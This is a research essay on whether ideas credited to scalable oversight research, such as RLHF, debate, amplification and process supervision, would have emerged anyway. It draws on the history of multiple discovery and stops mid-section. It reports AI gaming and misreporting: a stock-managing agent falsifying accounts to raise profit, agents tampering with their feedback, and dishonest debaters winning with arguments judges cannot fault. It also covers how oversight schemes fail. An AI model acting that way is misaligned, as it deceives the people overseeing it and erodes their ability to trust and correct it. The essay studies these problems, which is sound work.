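# Would the ideas credited to scalable oversight research have arisen without it?

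## The ideas in question and what it means to credit them

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems on tasks that the human supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues and gives two reasons for the problem: frequent human evaluation of a system's behaviour is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the second reason and defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs.

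Researchers in this field have published several grand schemes for such supervision. They have also published smaller ideas, or pieces of the schemes, that people now use for other purposes, such as training models to do mathematics or making chatbots helpful. People dispute whether those ideas would have arisen without the field, because researchers in neighbouring areas were working on similar things, some of them earlier.

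### Why supervision gets hard

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a hundred-page design document and the question "What are the largest risks in implementing this design?" To train a model on questions like this, somebody has to supply a training signal, meaning examples of good answers or scores for the model's own answers. If the design is for a chemical plant, an experienced engineer could write good answers for the model to imitate. If she can't write one, she may still recognize a good one, and can score what the model produces.

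Now suppose the worst risk comes from an interaction between a valve on page 12 and a pump on page 87, and the model's answer leaves it out. An engineer with an hour to spare will probably not notice. She approves the answer because it looks thorough, and training then pushes the model towards answers that look thorough. She could wait a few years to see whether the plant has an accident, but feedback that slow is nearly useless for training. Christiano and his co-authors call such tasks "beyond human scale". Their own examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network.

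More training against a weak judge can make a model worse. Geoffrey Irving, one of the field's founders, gave an example from the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A Go model that trains only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one.

Some evidence suggests that help from an AI system can narrow the gap, even when the system is unreliable. Bowman and colleagues had people answer exam questions, and questions about long passages under a time limit, while chatting with a language model that made mistakes. They did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model alone. Most proposals in the field go further and rely, openly or not, on breaking a hard task into parts that are easier to evaluate, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety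 of Large Language Models* (2024) notes.

### The main proposals

The starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of a system playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. From the choices they fitted a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's outputs, and then trained the system to get high scores. *B-Pref* (2021) sets out the fitting step. If R(A) is the total score the reward model gives to clip A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

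$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

so a lead of two points means a predicted preference of about 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores until the predictions match the choices people made. The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, which made it practical. It does nothing for the engineer, though: a reward model fitted to her approvals will share her blind spots.

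Iterated amplification is an attempt to fix that. The engineer answers the question with help from several copies of the current model. She asks one copy what could go wrong with the cooling system, asks another which parts depend on the pump, and combines the replies. The model is then trained to imitate the combined answer, and the process repeats with the slightly better model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human answering with access to model M, which is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M). At first M is no help, so the human does all the work. M then learns to give the easy answers, which lets the human give somewhat harder ones for M to learn next. Christiano and his co-authors tested this process on five toy algorithmic tasks, using a hand-coded program in place of the human. They conceded that the tests gave no evidence on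 whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest instead. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. If one debater names the cooling system as the largest risk, the other can point to the valve and the pump, so the judge reads two pages instead of a hundred. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper presents as an empirical question.

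Chain-of-thought reasoning is the intermediate steps a language model writes before its final answer. A model's internal activations are the numbers it computes while producing an output. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations to detect some property, such as whether the model represents a statement as true.

An interactive proof is a protocol from complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check) in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. In the textbook example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to him, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. This illustrates completeness,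 which means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row. This illustrates soundness, which means that any prover, however powerful, has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim. The protocol is attractive for oversight because the verifier can check the claim without being able to see colour himself.

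### Six ideas and their rival sources

Three other areas could plausibly have produced the ideas credited to scalable oversight. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside models and routinely use probes. Complexity theorists have worked on interactive proofs since the 1980s. Capabilities researchers try to make AI systems better at tasks and will adopt whatever training method does that.

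| Idea | What it is | Who else might have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | Feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, where outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result only | Capabilities researchers |
| Latent knowledge elicitation | Getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where people cannot check the report | Interpretability researchers |
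| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge | Complexity theorists, capabilities researchers |
| Checkability training | Training a model to produce solutions that a weaker checker, human or machine, can verify | Complexity theorists |
| Iterated amplification | A model imitates a person who has copies of the model to help, in repeated rounds | Capabilities researchers |
| RLHF | Training a model against a reward model fitted to people's judgements | Capabilities researchers |

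### The people and organisations

A small group made the early proposals. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, co-wrote all three papers described above. Christiano did his doctorate in Berkeley's computer science theory group, according to METR's profile *Paul Christiano*. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he worked from 2017 to 2021, and joined its board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Between those roles he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He also sat on the board of Ought, a nonprofit that ran experiments on whether people can answer hard questions by dividing them up, and advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to his EA Forum profile.

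Irving co-led a project on neural theorem proving at Google Brain, according to LawZero's biography *Geoffrey Irving*. He then led a safety team at OpenAI and, after that, the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence. Jan Leike was at DeepMind when he co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper with Christiano, then ran alignment work at OpenAI, and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

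These moves matter for assigning credit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) repaired a gap in the theory of debate. The work was done at DeepMind, a different company from the one where debate began, but Irving had also worked on the original proposal, so the paper doesn't show a second group arriving at the topic independently.

### Four questions about credit

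Credit often means priority, which belongs to whoever published first. Counterfactual credit is the difference a research programme made to an idea, compared with what would have happened without the programme. The two can differ greatly. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Bell got the patent, but telephones would have arrived almost as soon if he had never existed.

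It takes some care to say what "without the programme" means here. Deleting Christiano and Irving from history would be the wrong test, because both had other careers open to them, one in complexity theory and the other in machine learning for mathematics, and might have reached some of the same ideas from there. The more useful comparison keeps the people and removes the shared problem, along with the teams and grants that existed to work on it. "Would it have arisen anyway?" then splits into four questions:

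- Would the idea exist at all?
- When would it have come?
- In what form, and for what purpose?
- Would anyone have used it?

Most technical ideas would probably have arisen eventually, so whether an idea would have arisen at all is little basis for deciding how much credit the research deserves. When it would have arisen usually matters more. Chatbots became a mass product only in late 2022, and in a field moving that fast, a two-year delay is long.

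Two methods can have nearly the same form but different purposes. In 2017 capabilities researchers published expert iteration, a training loop in which search improves a model's outputs and the model then learns to imitate the improved outputs. Iterated amplification is nearly the same loop, as Christiano and colleagues said in 2018. They claimed that expert iteration needs an external objective, such as winning at Go, and amplification does not. Somebody who develops the loop to win board games has a method for tasks with a score, but does not yet have one for the engineer's question, which has no score.

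*Safetywashing* (2024) reported that scalable oversight had caught on among researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but had "seen limited engagement from the broader AI research community". This could mean that nobody else would have pursued the ideas, but it fits equally well with the wider field having got what it needed in other ways. Only the histories of particular ideas can separate these explanations, and even they give indirect evidence, since nobody can rerun the 2010s without the programme.

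### Why the answer matters

Nobody has yet shown that the full schemes work on systems much stronger than their overseers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled oversight as a game between unequal players and estimated how often it succeeds when the stronger side is 400 points ahead on an Elo scale, as used in chess ratings. Debate succeeded most often, at 51.7%, while the other three games ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when people debated physics problems in experiments at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. He said there is still no good solution. He also said that the leading companies' safety plans all include some version of scalable oversight, so the schemes may yet prove useful.

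A funder judging whether the programme has been worth it so far has to look largely at the by-products. Some grants were modest, such as the little over $260,000 that ARC had received from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, though salaries at OpenAI and DeepMind must have cost far more. A by-product could justify much of that spending if it arrived three years early, but it justifies very little if it would have appeared the same year without the programme, however widely people use it now.

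The other reason is that the same ideas may have sped up AI capabilities, which many people in the field regard as a harm. As early as 2018, Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting a training signal on tasks beyond human judgement. It would let systems perform new tasks, and it would let people specify complex goals better, which would help make AI beneficial. If the programme brought RLHF forward by two years, and good chatbots depended on RLHF, then the programme also brought good chatbots forward. A defender can credit the programme without also blaming it only for ideas that would have taken a different form or been used differently if others had developed them, and this has to be argued separately for each idea.

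## What citations, testimony and rediscovery can show

For about two centuries people have collected cases in which several discoverers reached the same idea. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. These collections give a rough sense of how often an idea would have arisen anyway, but settling a particular case takes evidence about who cited whom, what the people involved remember, and whether anyone else reached the idea independently.

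### Are discoveries inevitable?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever is working on it. For example, at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked of this case, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, 2010, *Convergence*).

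Robert Merton, a pioneer of the sociology of science, called repeated discoveries "multiples" and discoveries with one discoverer "singletons". In 1961 he argued that singletons are the cases that need special explanation, because "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). For instance, many of Henry Cavendish's findings stayed unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them.

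It is hard to see what record could refute Merton's hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, since any apparent singleton might be a discovery that others would have made if one person had not finished first. Merton himself called it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis", a phrase that *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes. Ione's *Multiple Discovery* (1999) reports critics' complaint that the theory does not explain singletons.

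Two years later, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote more cautiously that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that were "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many people have to work on it before a solution becomes likely. Merton argued that if a funder pays only one team to avoid duplication, the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a while. This matters for scalable oversight, where a small group made the early proposals. Even if other researchers could have reached the same ideas, someone may still have had to be paid to work on them.

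Another objection is that such lists often group different things under one name. Ogburn and Thomas found five men with claims to the steamboat, but two steamboats may share little beyond being boats with steam engines. According to INSEAD Knowledge, social scientists have argued for decades about what counts as a twin discovery, since two people can reach an idea by different routes and describe it in different words.

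Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, dealt with this by grading the matches. He took about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and separated three kinds of duplication:

- Somebody else had described the idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked.
- Somebody else had made a serious attempt to build it.
- Somebody else had succeeded or come close.

Potter found duplication of some kind for 105 of the inventions (55%), and multiple successes or near-successes for 72 (38%). The transistor falls in the first group. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs built one, but he probably never made his, and with the materials of the time he would almost certainly have failed. Even the stricter count includes Charles Parsons's steam turbine, although Gustaf de Laval's earlier turbine was a different type of machine.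 Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invented almost all significant new technologies nearly simultaneously, but Potter's stricter figure is well below that.

Duplication is much rarer in ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure it. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project, from which Clancy infers a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. US patent disputes between rival inventors give a rate of only about 0.02%. Much of the gap between these figures and Potter's probably exists because he started with a list of famous inventions.

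### What a lone discoverer proves

Chance alone can produce a long list of multiples. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who spent a decade compiling 1,434 of them, compared such lists with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many opportunities and a small chance at each. Here the opportunities are researchers, each with a small and independent chance of reaching a given idea. If an idea gets λ independent discoverers on average, the probability that it gets exactly k is

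$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

Suppose that λ is 1 and that there are 1,000 possible ideas. Then 368 of them have no discoverer, 368 have one, 184 have two, and 80 have three or more. Researchers find 632 ideas, 58% of which have a single discoverer. A historian who collected the 264 ideas with two or more discoverers could conclude that discovery is inevitable, even though nobody found 37% of the possible ideas.

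Changing λ shows how little a single discoverer reveals about how easily an idea could have been missed.

| Average number of discoverers (λ) | Chance that nobody finds the idea | Share of found ideas with one discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 77% |
| 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% |

A lone discoverer is weak evidence that the person was indispensable. Suppose a defender of a research programme thinks its idea was a long shot (λ = 0.1), a sceptic thinks it was likely to come anyway (λ = 2), and the record shows only one discoverer. That outcome had a 95% chance on the defender's view and a 31% chance on the sceptic's, so it favours the defender by about three to one. Somebody who began at ten to one for the sceptic should still side with the sceptic.

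In practice, the evidence from rediscovery is weaker still. Once a result is published, as Clancy notes, the people best able to rediscover it tend to hear about it and work on something else. A rival who was six months behind may therefore leave no record of having been close.

The simple Poisson model also underestimates how many ideas have many discoverers. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, counted the discoverers of each multiple in four datasets, including Merton's 264 cases and Simonton's 1,434, and found this in all four. The natural explanation is that attention is uneven and no single λ fits every idea.

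One of the four datasets relies on a "disruption index", which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the sources it built on. Li and colleagues treat papers that displace the same older source as multiples, as when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each reformulated Kurt Gödel's results in the 1930s. One missing citation can swing the index from one extreme to the other, according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), and the index can hide simultaneous discoveries if one of the papers cites the other. The long tail also appears in the three datasets that don't use the index, so that finding looks fairly safe. Li and colleagues also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but this doesn't follow from the long tail, because a list of multiples leaves out every idea that nobody found.

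In 2024 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked for examples of discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. He thought people who want their research to make a difference should study these instead of the famous discoveries that several people made independently. One of his tentative examples was Claude Shannon's information theory, because the closest earlier work he knew of was 20 years old and had none of the core ideas.

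One reply was that a singleton is hard to verify unless the discovery was neglected for a long time, as Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity were. Neglect gives other people time to find the idea independently. But several scientists rediscovered Mendel's laws decades later, so Mendel may not have made much difference either. Shannon's field took up his work quickly, which could mean that the field was ready for the idea and that competitors never got the chance to publish.

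The same reply listed evidence that might be persuasive, including a subject that had languished for decades until somebody paid for a large institute, which then produced major advances. Scalable oversight resembles this a little because it had dedicated teams and grants, though it is a young field. The reply also cautioned that the funder may have picked the field because it was about to advance, and that caution applies here too.

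### Citations

Citations are the easiest part of a lineage to trace, but they don't prove influence. A paper on training models to do mathematics may cite an earlier paper on oversight without having grown out of it, because authors also cite work to show that they know the field, to satisfy reviewers, or to support a claim they had already decided to make.

For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,380 corresponding authors in 15 disciplines, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. They asked each author how they had found particular papers cited in their own recent work, at what stage of the project they had found them, how closely they had read them, and how much the papers had influenced them. Respondents reported little or no influence for 54% of citations.

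Citations of famous papers were two to three times as likely to reflect real influence as citations of less famous ones, and authors had found the famous papers earlier and read them more closely. Fame itself seems to explain some of this. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed citation counts to some respondents and hid them from others, and respondents who saw a low count thought less of the paper. So a citation of a well-known oversight paper is probably better evidence of influence than a citation of an obscure one. It still doesn't show that the citing authors needed the paper, because they might have taken the same idea from a less famous one.

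Ideas can also influence people who don't cite them. People pick up ideas from talks, forum posts and colleagues, then cite the closest formal publication or nothing. Citation chains for process supervision, for example, often stop at published experiments and miss the earlier informal writing. An idea can also become so familiar that people stop citing its source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Papers that use derivatives, for instance, don't usually cite Leibniz. Raw citation counts are therefore particularly misleading for the most successful ideas, which may be cited less just as they come into wide use.

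The most useful citations are specific. A string of eight references after the words "prior work" shows very little, but if a methods section adopts another paper's training objective and explains what it changes, a reader can see what the later paper took from the earlier one.

### Testimony

The people involved often know things that no paper records, such as which conversation started a project or which rival worried them. But they have reputations at stake, and knowing how things turned out affects how they remember events.

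Merton's best example is Sigmund Freud. Freud's biographer Ernest Jones wrote that Freud "was never interested in questions of priority", but Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber identified more than 150 occasions on which he showed such an interest. Freud also changed his account of who created psychoanalysis. Lecturing in America in 1909, he credited his older colleague Josef Breuer. In 1914, after friends suggested that he had been too generous, he concluded that he must be the originator of everything particularly characteristic in it. Anyone relying on only one of these statements would get the history badly wrong.

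Even people who are trying to be fair can forget where an idea came from. Freud traced several of his apparently original ideas back to things he had read and forgotten. Someone who sincerely reports thinking of an idea alone may have heard it in a seminar three years earlier.

Hindsight distorts testimony about what would have happened otherwise even more. Once a method works, it looks obvious, and researchers elsewhere will sincerely say they were about to try it. Some of them were, and a document written before the result came out, such as an email, a draft or a grant application, can show which.

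AI safety researchers may want credit for an idea when people admire it, and may stress how inevitable it was when people blame it for speeding up AI. Pioneers of RLHF therefore have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much difference their work made. Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. In 2018, Christiano and his co-authors weakened their own claim to novelty by pointing out how close iterated amplification was to expert iteration, which is a good reason to believe them on that point.

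### When a rediscovery counts

A rediscovery is the best evidence that an idea would have come anyway, provided it was independent. Thomas Hancock developed a way to vulcanize rubber, as Charles Goodyear had, but he apparently began only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Potter excluded such cases where he could identify them, but often he couldn't. For example, Werner von Siemens had access to a publication describing Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, and nobody seems to know whether it gave him the idea for his own.

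A rediscovery is evidence that an idea would have arisen without scalable oversight research only if the two groups were separate in staff, reading and funding. Staff includes advisers and people who changed employers, as Irving did between his two papers on debate. Reading includes talks and conversations, and a missing citation doesn't prove that nobody had read the earlier work. Precursors are easier to judge because work that predates scalable oversight research can't have been copied from it.

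Shared funding limits what rediscovery can show, even when two teams have never met or read each other's work. Both teams might exist because the same grant-maker wanted somebody to work on supervising powerful AI, in which case neither would exist without the programme. If they reached the same idea, that would show that people who work on the problem tend to reach it, but not that people outside the programme would have.

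A failure on any of these points makes the second group's success weak evidence about what would have happened without the first, but it doesn't prove copying.

Clancy describes some rough experiments, created by war and politics, that test how much separated scientific communities rediscover. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended, which suggests that their research was diverging rather than following a fixed path.

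The Cold War had a similar effect in mathematics. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, it's far from clear that renewed contact transformed American mathematics. The most important ideas may have already crossed the border, or both sides may have found them.

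Machine learning has had no comparable barrier, since researchers routinely post their papers online. Independent rediscoveries are therefore rare once an idea has been published, even if the idea was easy to find. Most of the usable evidence comes instead from precursors and from work already under way elsewhere when the idea came out.

### Dividing credit between two groups

If the evidence shows that either of two groups could have produced an idea, how much credit should each get? In an invented example, an idea needs capable language models (A) and at least one group to think of it, either an oversight group (B) or a capabilities group (C).

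We assign simple counterfactual credit by removing one contributor at a time and checking whether the idea would still have arisen. Suppose an idea depended on A's work and on either group B or group C to produce it. A gets full credit, but B and C each get none because the other group would have produced the idea anyway. This is awkward, because removing both groups would lose the idea.

Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by averaging each contributor's credit over every order in which the contributors could arrive. In each order, the contributor whose arrival makes the idea possible gets the credit.

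| Order of arrival | Who makes the idea possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Shares calculated this way always add up to the whole, which makes them a reasonable way to split a prize. Simple counterfactual credits may not add up, since two groups would each get 100% for an idea that needed both.

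If group B would produce the idea in January 2022 and group C would produce it independently in January 2024, removing B would delay the idea by two years, while removing C would change nothing. B's counterfactual credit is then 24 months of lead time, which is much more useful to know than the zero B would get if dates were ignored.

Shapley values can also take dates into account, but they then depend on when the counting stops. If we count the months of having the idea up to the end of 2026, the shares are 36 for A, 18 for B and 6 for C. If we count to the end of 2036, B's share rises to 38 months, but its lead time is still 24 months. Lead time is therefore the better measure for a funder who wants to know what a programme achieved.

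Rediscovery is also imperfect evidence, because the recorded date for C may differ from when C would have reached the idea without B. If C read B's paper and built on it, C published earlier than it would have otherwise, which makes B look more replaceable than it was. If C dropped its own project because B had published, the record may contain no date for C, which makes B look less replaceable than it was. Some of B's staff might also have joined C if B had never existed, and C would then have reached the idea sooner.

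Calculating lead time afterwards also ignores the chance, when the funder had to decide, that C would fail. If each group had an independent 60% chance of success, funding both instead of one would raise the chance of getting the idea from 60% to 84%. Merton likewise argued that, for hard problems in general, funding several teams may be worthwhile even if only one turns out to have been necessary.

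### Which ideas people notice

The choice of ideas to study introduces a selection effect. People outside the field mostly notice the scalable oversight ideas that help them build better AI systems. These are also the ideas that somebody else was most likely to find, because capabilities researchers had their own reasons to look for them and there are many more capabilities researchers than oversight researchers.

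Research in structural biology supports this. The most popular cluster of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster, and papers on proteins with several independent discoverers received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for those with only one. Clancy calculates that if someone else has a 2–3% chance each year of publishing an abandoned idea, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. For an important idea with a 10% annual chance, this falls to 12%, but the typical delay is still between six and seven years. A typical delay of two years would require an annual chance of about 30%.

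Six well-known ideas are a biased sample of what the programme produced. They leave out the failures, so they will tend to make the programme look more useful than its average output would suggest. They also leave out most of the ideas that only an oversight researcher would want, which will tend to make the programme look more replaceable.

Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter's results give some reason to doubt this. His list includes inventions that people recognized as important only later, and duplication was still common. He calls that weak evidence, because he didn't measure the rate for them separately. An oversight method needed only once AI systems outperform their supervisors would be this kind of idea, since capabilities researchers would have had little reason to look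 for it early, even if they might all want it later.

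## Process supervision: from alignment posts to reward models for mathematics

Within a year, three teams applied process supervision to mathematics by training models to judge the individual steps of a solution. A team from Peking University and Microsoft published first, in June 2022, followed by DeepMind in November 2022 and OpenAI in May 2023. DeepMind and OpenAI cited alignment researchers who had argued on safety grounds for supervising process, but the Peking University and Microsoft team cited none of them.

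Judged by those dates alone, the oversight field deserves little credit for the idea. But alignment researchers wanted to supervise steps for a reason that has little to do with mathematical accuracy.

### Approval in place of results

In 2014 Christiano described approval-directed agents. Such an agent chooses the action that its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length, whereas a goal-directed agent chooses the action whose consequences will score best against its objective. Suppose a shop owner uses an AI system to manage her stock. If its objective is a high profit figure, it can achieve that by falsifying the accounts. If it instead does whatever she would approve of, falsifying them is a bad choice, because she would be rating the falsification itself and not the resulting figure.

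Christiano argued that an overseer who judged outcomes directly would, in principle, need to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Judging one proposed action is much less demanding, and he expected that in most situations it would keep the benefits of goal-directed behaviour.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), by Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues, turned part of this into an algorithm. The researchers showed that standard reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, gives agents an incentive to tamper with the feedback they learn from. Asking the user to approve each action doesn't remove the incentive, because an action can change what the user says about it.

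Their fix was to separate the action the agent takes from the action it asks about. Write A(q) for the user's honest approval of an action q, and C(a) for the corruption that results when the agent takes action a. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken receives A(a) + C(a), so training favours actions with a large C. If the agent asks about some other action q, chosen independently, it receives

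$$A(q) + C(a)$$

The corruption is now the same whichever q the agent asked about, so it gives no action an advantage. This works only if tampering shifts the user's ratings of all actions equally, which the researchers admitted is a strong assumption. The method also needed a lot of data, although it performed well without tampering in a simulated 3D environment.

The terms "process" and "outcomes" became more widely known in April 2022, when Ought published the post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. In it, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. At the other, they train the whole system to get good final results.

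One of their examples is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. A process-based system would look for studies, check whether each was a randomized trial on similar people, discard those that weren't, and summarize the rest. An outcome-based system would go straight from question to answer and learn from how well its answers scored.

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process-based systems on grounds of both capabilities and safety. Such systems could help with tasks that lack outcome data, such as forecasting a policy's effects over several decades. They would also be harder to corrupt, since they would have no outcome measure to game.

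Ought wrote that its post has "almost no new ideas" and gave most of the credit for any new ones to Christiano and Uesato, though it had an interest in claiming more credit.

It also shows that much of the influence went from Uesato at DeepMind to Ought, the reverse of what the citations suggest. Uesato had discussed the ideas with Ought and commented on a draft of the post before *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, November 2022) cited it as a source for the distinction between process and outcomes. Christiano, Ought and Uesato form a single lineage, so their agreement isn't evidence that several people found the idea separately.

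### Verifiers for school mathematics

Teachers have long marked pupils' working as well as their answers. By the 1980s, computer tutors for algebra and programming were doing the same, correcting students at the line where they made the mistake.

Reinforcement learning has had a similar technique for decades, called reward shaping, which pays a system for progress before it reaches its goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one family of such payments is safe to add. Let Φ(s) estimate how promising a situation s is, and let γ be the discount on future rewards. Then a bonus of

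$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from s to s′ never changes which behaviour is best, though it can make that behaviour much quicker to learn. The outcome stays in charge. Christiano's proposal had the opposite aim, which was to stop outcomes from deciding what the system learns.

Uesato and colleagues list some more recent precursors. Neural Turing Machines, from 2014, were trained on tasks such as sorting using only the final result. Neural Programmer-Interpreters, from 2015, learned to imitate every step of a program, which needed more detailed supervision but generalized better. So capabilities researchers had compared the two kinds of supervision on toy tasks years before Ought named them. They lacked a model that wrote out its reasoning in ordinary language. Once language models could do that, anyone who wanted to improve the reasoning could mark its individual steps.

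The immediate starting point was Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a project at OpenAI. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take between two and eight steps to solve. They then trained a verifier, which is what this line of work often calls a reward model:

1. Train a language model briefly on written solutions.
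2. Have it produce 100 solutions to each training problem.
3. Label each solution correct or incorrect by looking only at the final answer.
4. Train a second model to predict the label.

At test time the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Cobbe and colleagues wanted better performance for a given amount of data and computing, and they presented their work that way. Yet they ran into two problems that an oversight researcher would recognize. Some solutions reached the right answer through bad reasoning, and the labels counted these as correct. Results also got worse when the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from, apparently because the search had begun to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They found too that a verifier that made a prediction after every token (a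 word or piece of a word) ended up better than one that scored only the complete solution, and they suspected that the extra predictions led it to assess the reasoning throughout. These are all reasons to want labels on individual steps, and none of them depends on a worry about powerful AI.

Eight months later a different team produced such labels without asking anyone to read the steps. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, observed that a solution with a wrong answer can still contain good steps. They compared the intermediate results in each wrong solution with those in solutions that had reached the right answer. They marked the first result that appeared in none of the successful solutions as a mistake, along with everything after it. For tasks without numbers, they used a small language model to check whether two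 steps meant the same thing. They then trained the verifier on a weighted sum of two losses, one for the whole solution and one for the steps.

With the strongest of three models, a simple majority vote among 100 solutions got 76.7% of GSM8K problems right. Their method got 82.3% without the step labels and slightly less, 81.5%, with them. The labels raised accuracy from 30.6% to 30.9% with the weakest model and from 68.9% to 70.2% with the middle one. On a set of common-sense questions, the labels added about one point with each model. They did seem to make the chosen solutions tidier. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with unnecessary steps fell from 31% to 20%.

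Li and colleagues cite two earlier papers on verifiers, by Cobbe's group and by Jianhao Shen and colleagues, and nothing from the oversight literature. They might have seen Ought's post, which came out two months earlier, but there is no sign that they did, and their explanation of where the idea came from is complete without it. None of them was on the oversight teams. This case does well against the standards for a rediscovery.

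Its weakest point is that Li's team built on Cobbe's paper. One of that paper's authors, John Schulman, had also co-written the 2016 paper that named scalable oversight. His involvement is weak evidence that verifiers came out of the oversight programme, because Cobbe and colleagues describe Shen's method, which trained one model both to write and to rank solutions, as concurrent and very similar to theirs. If Cobbe's paper had never appeared, Li's team could have started from Shen's.

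### DeepMind's comparison

Uesato's team at DeepMind drew on both traditions. It included Irving as well as Kumar, who had worked on tampering. The team took its outcome reward model from Cobbe's group and its voting rule for choosing answers from Li's, and it trained its models by expert iteration.

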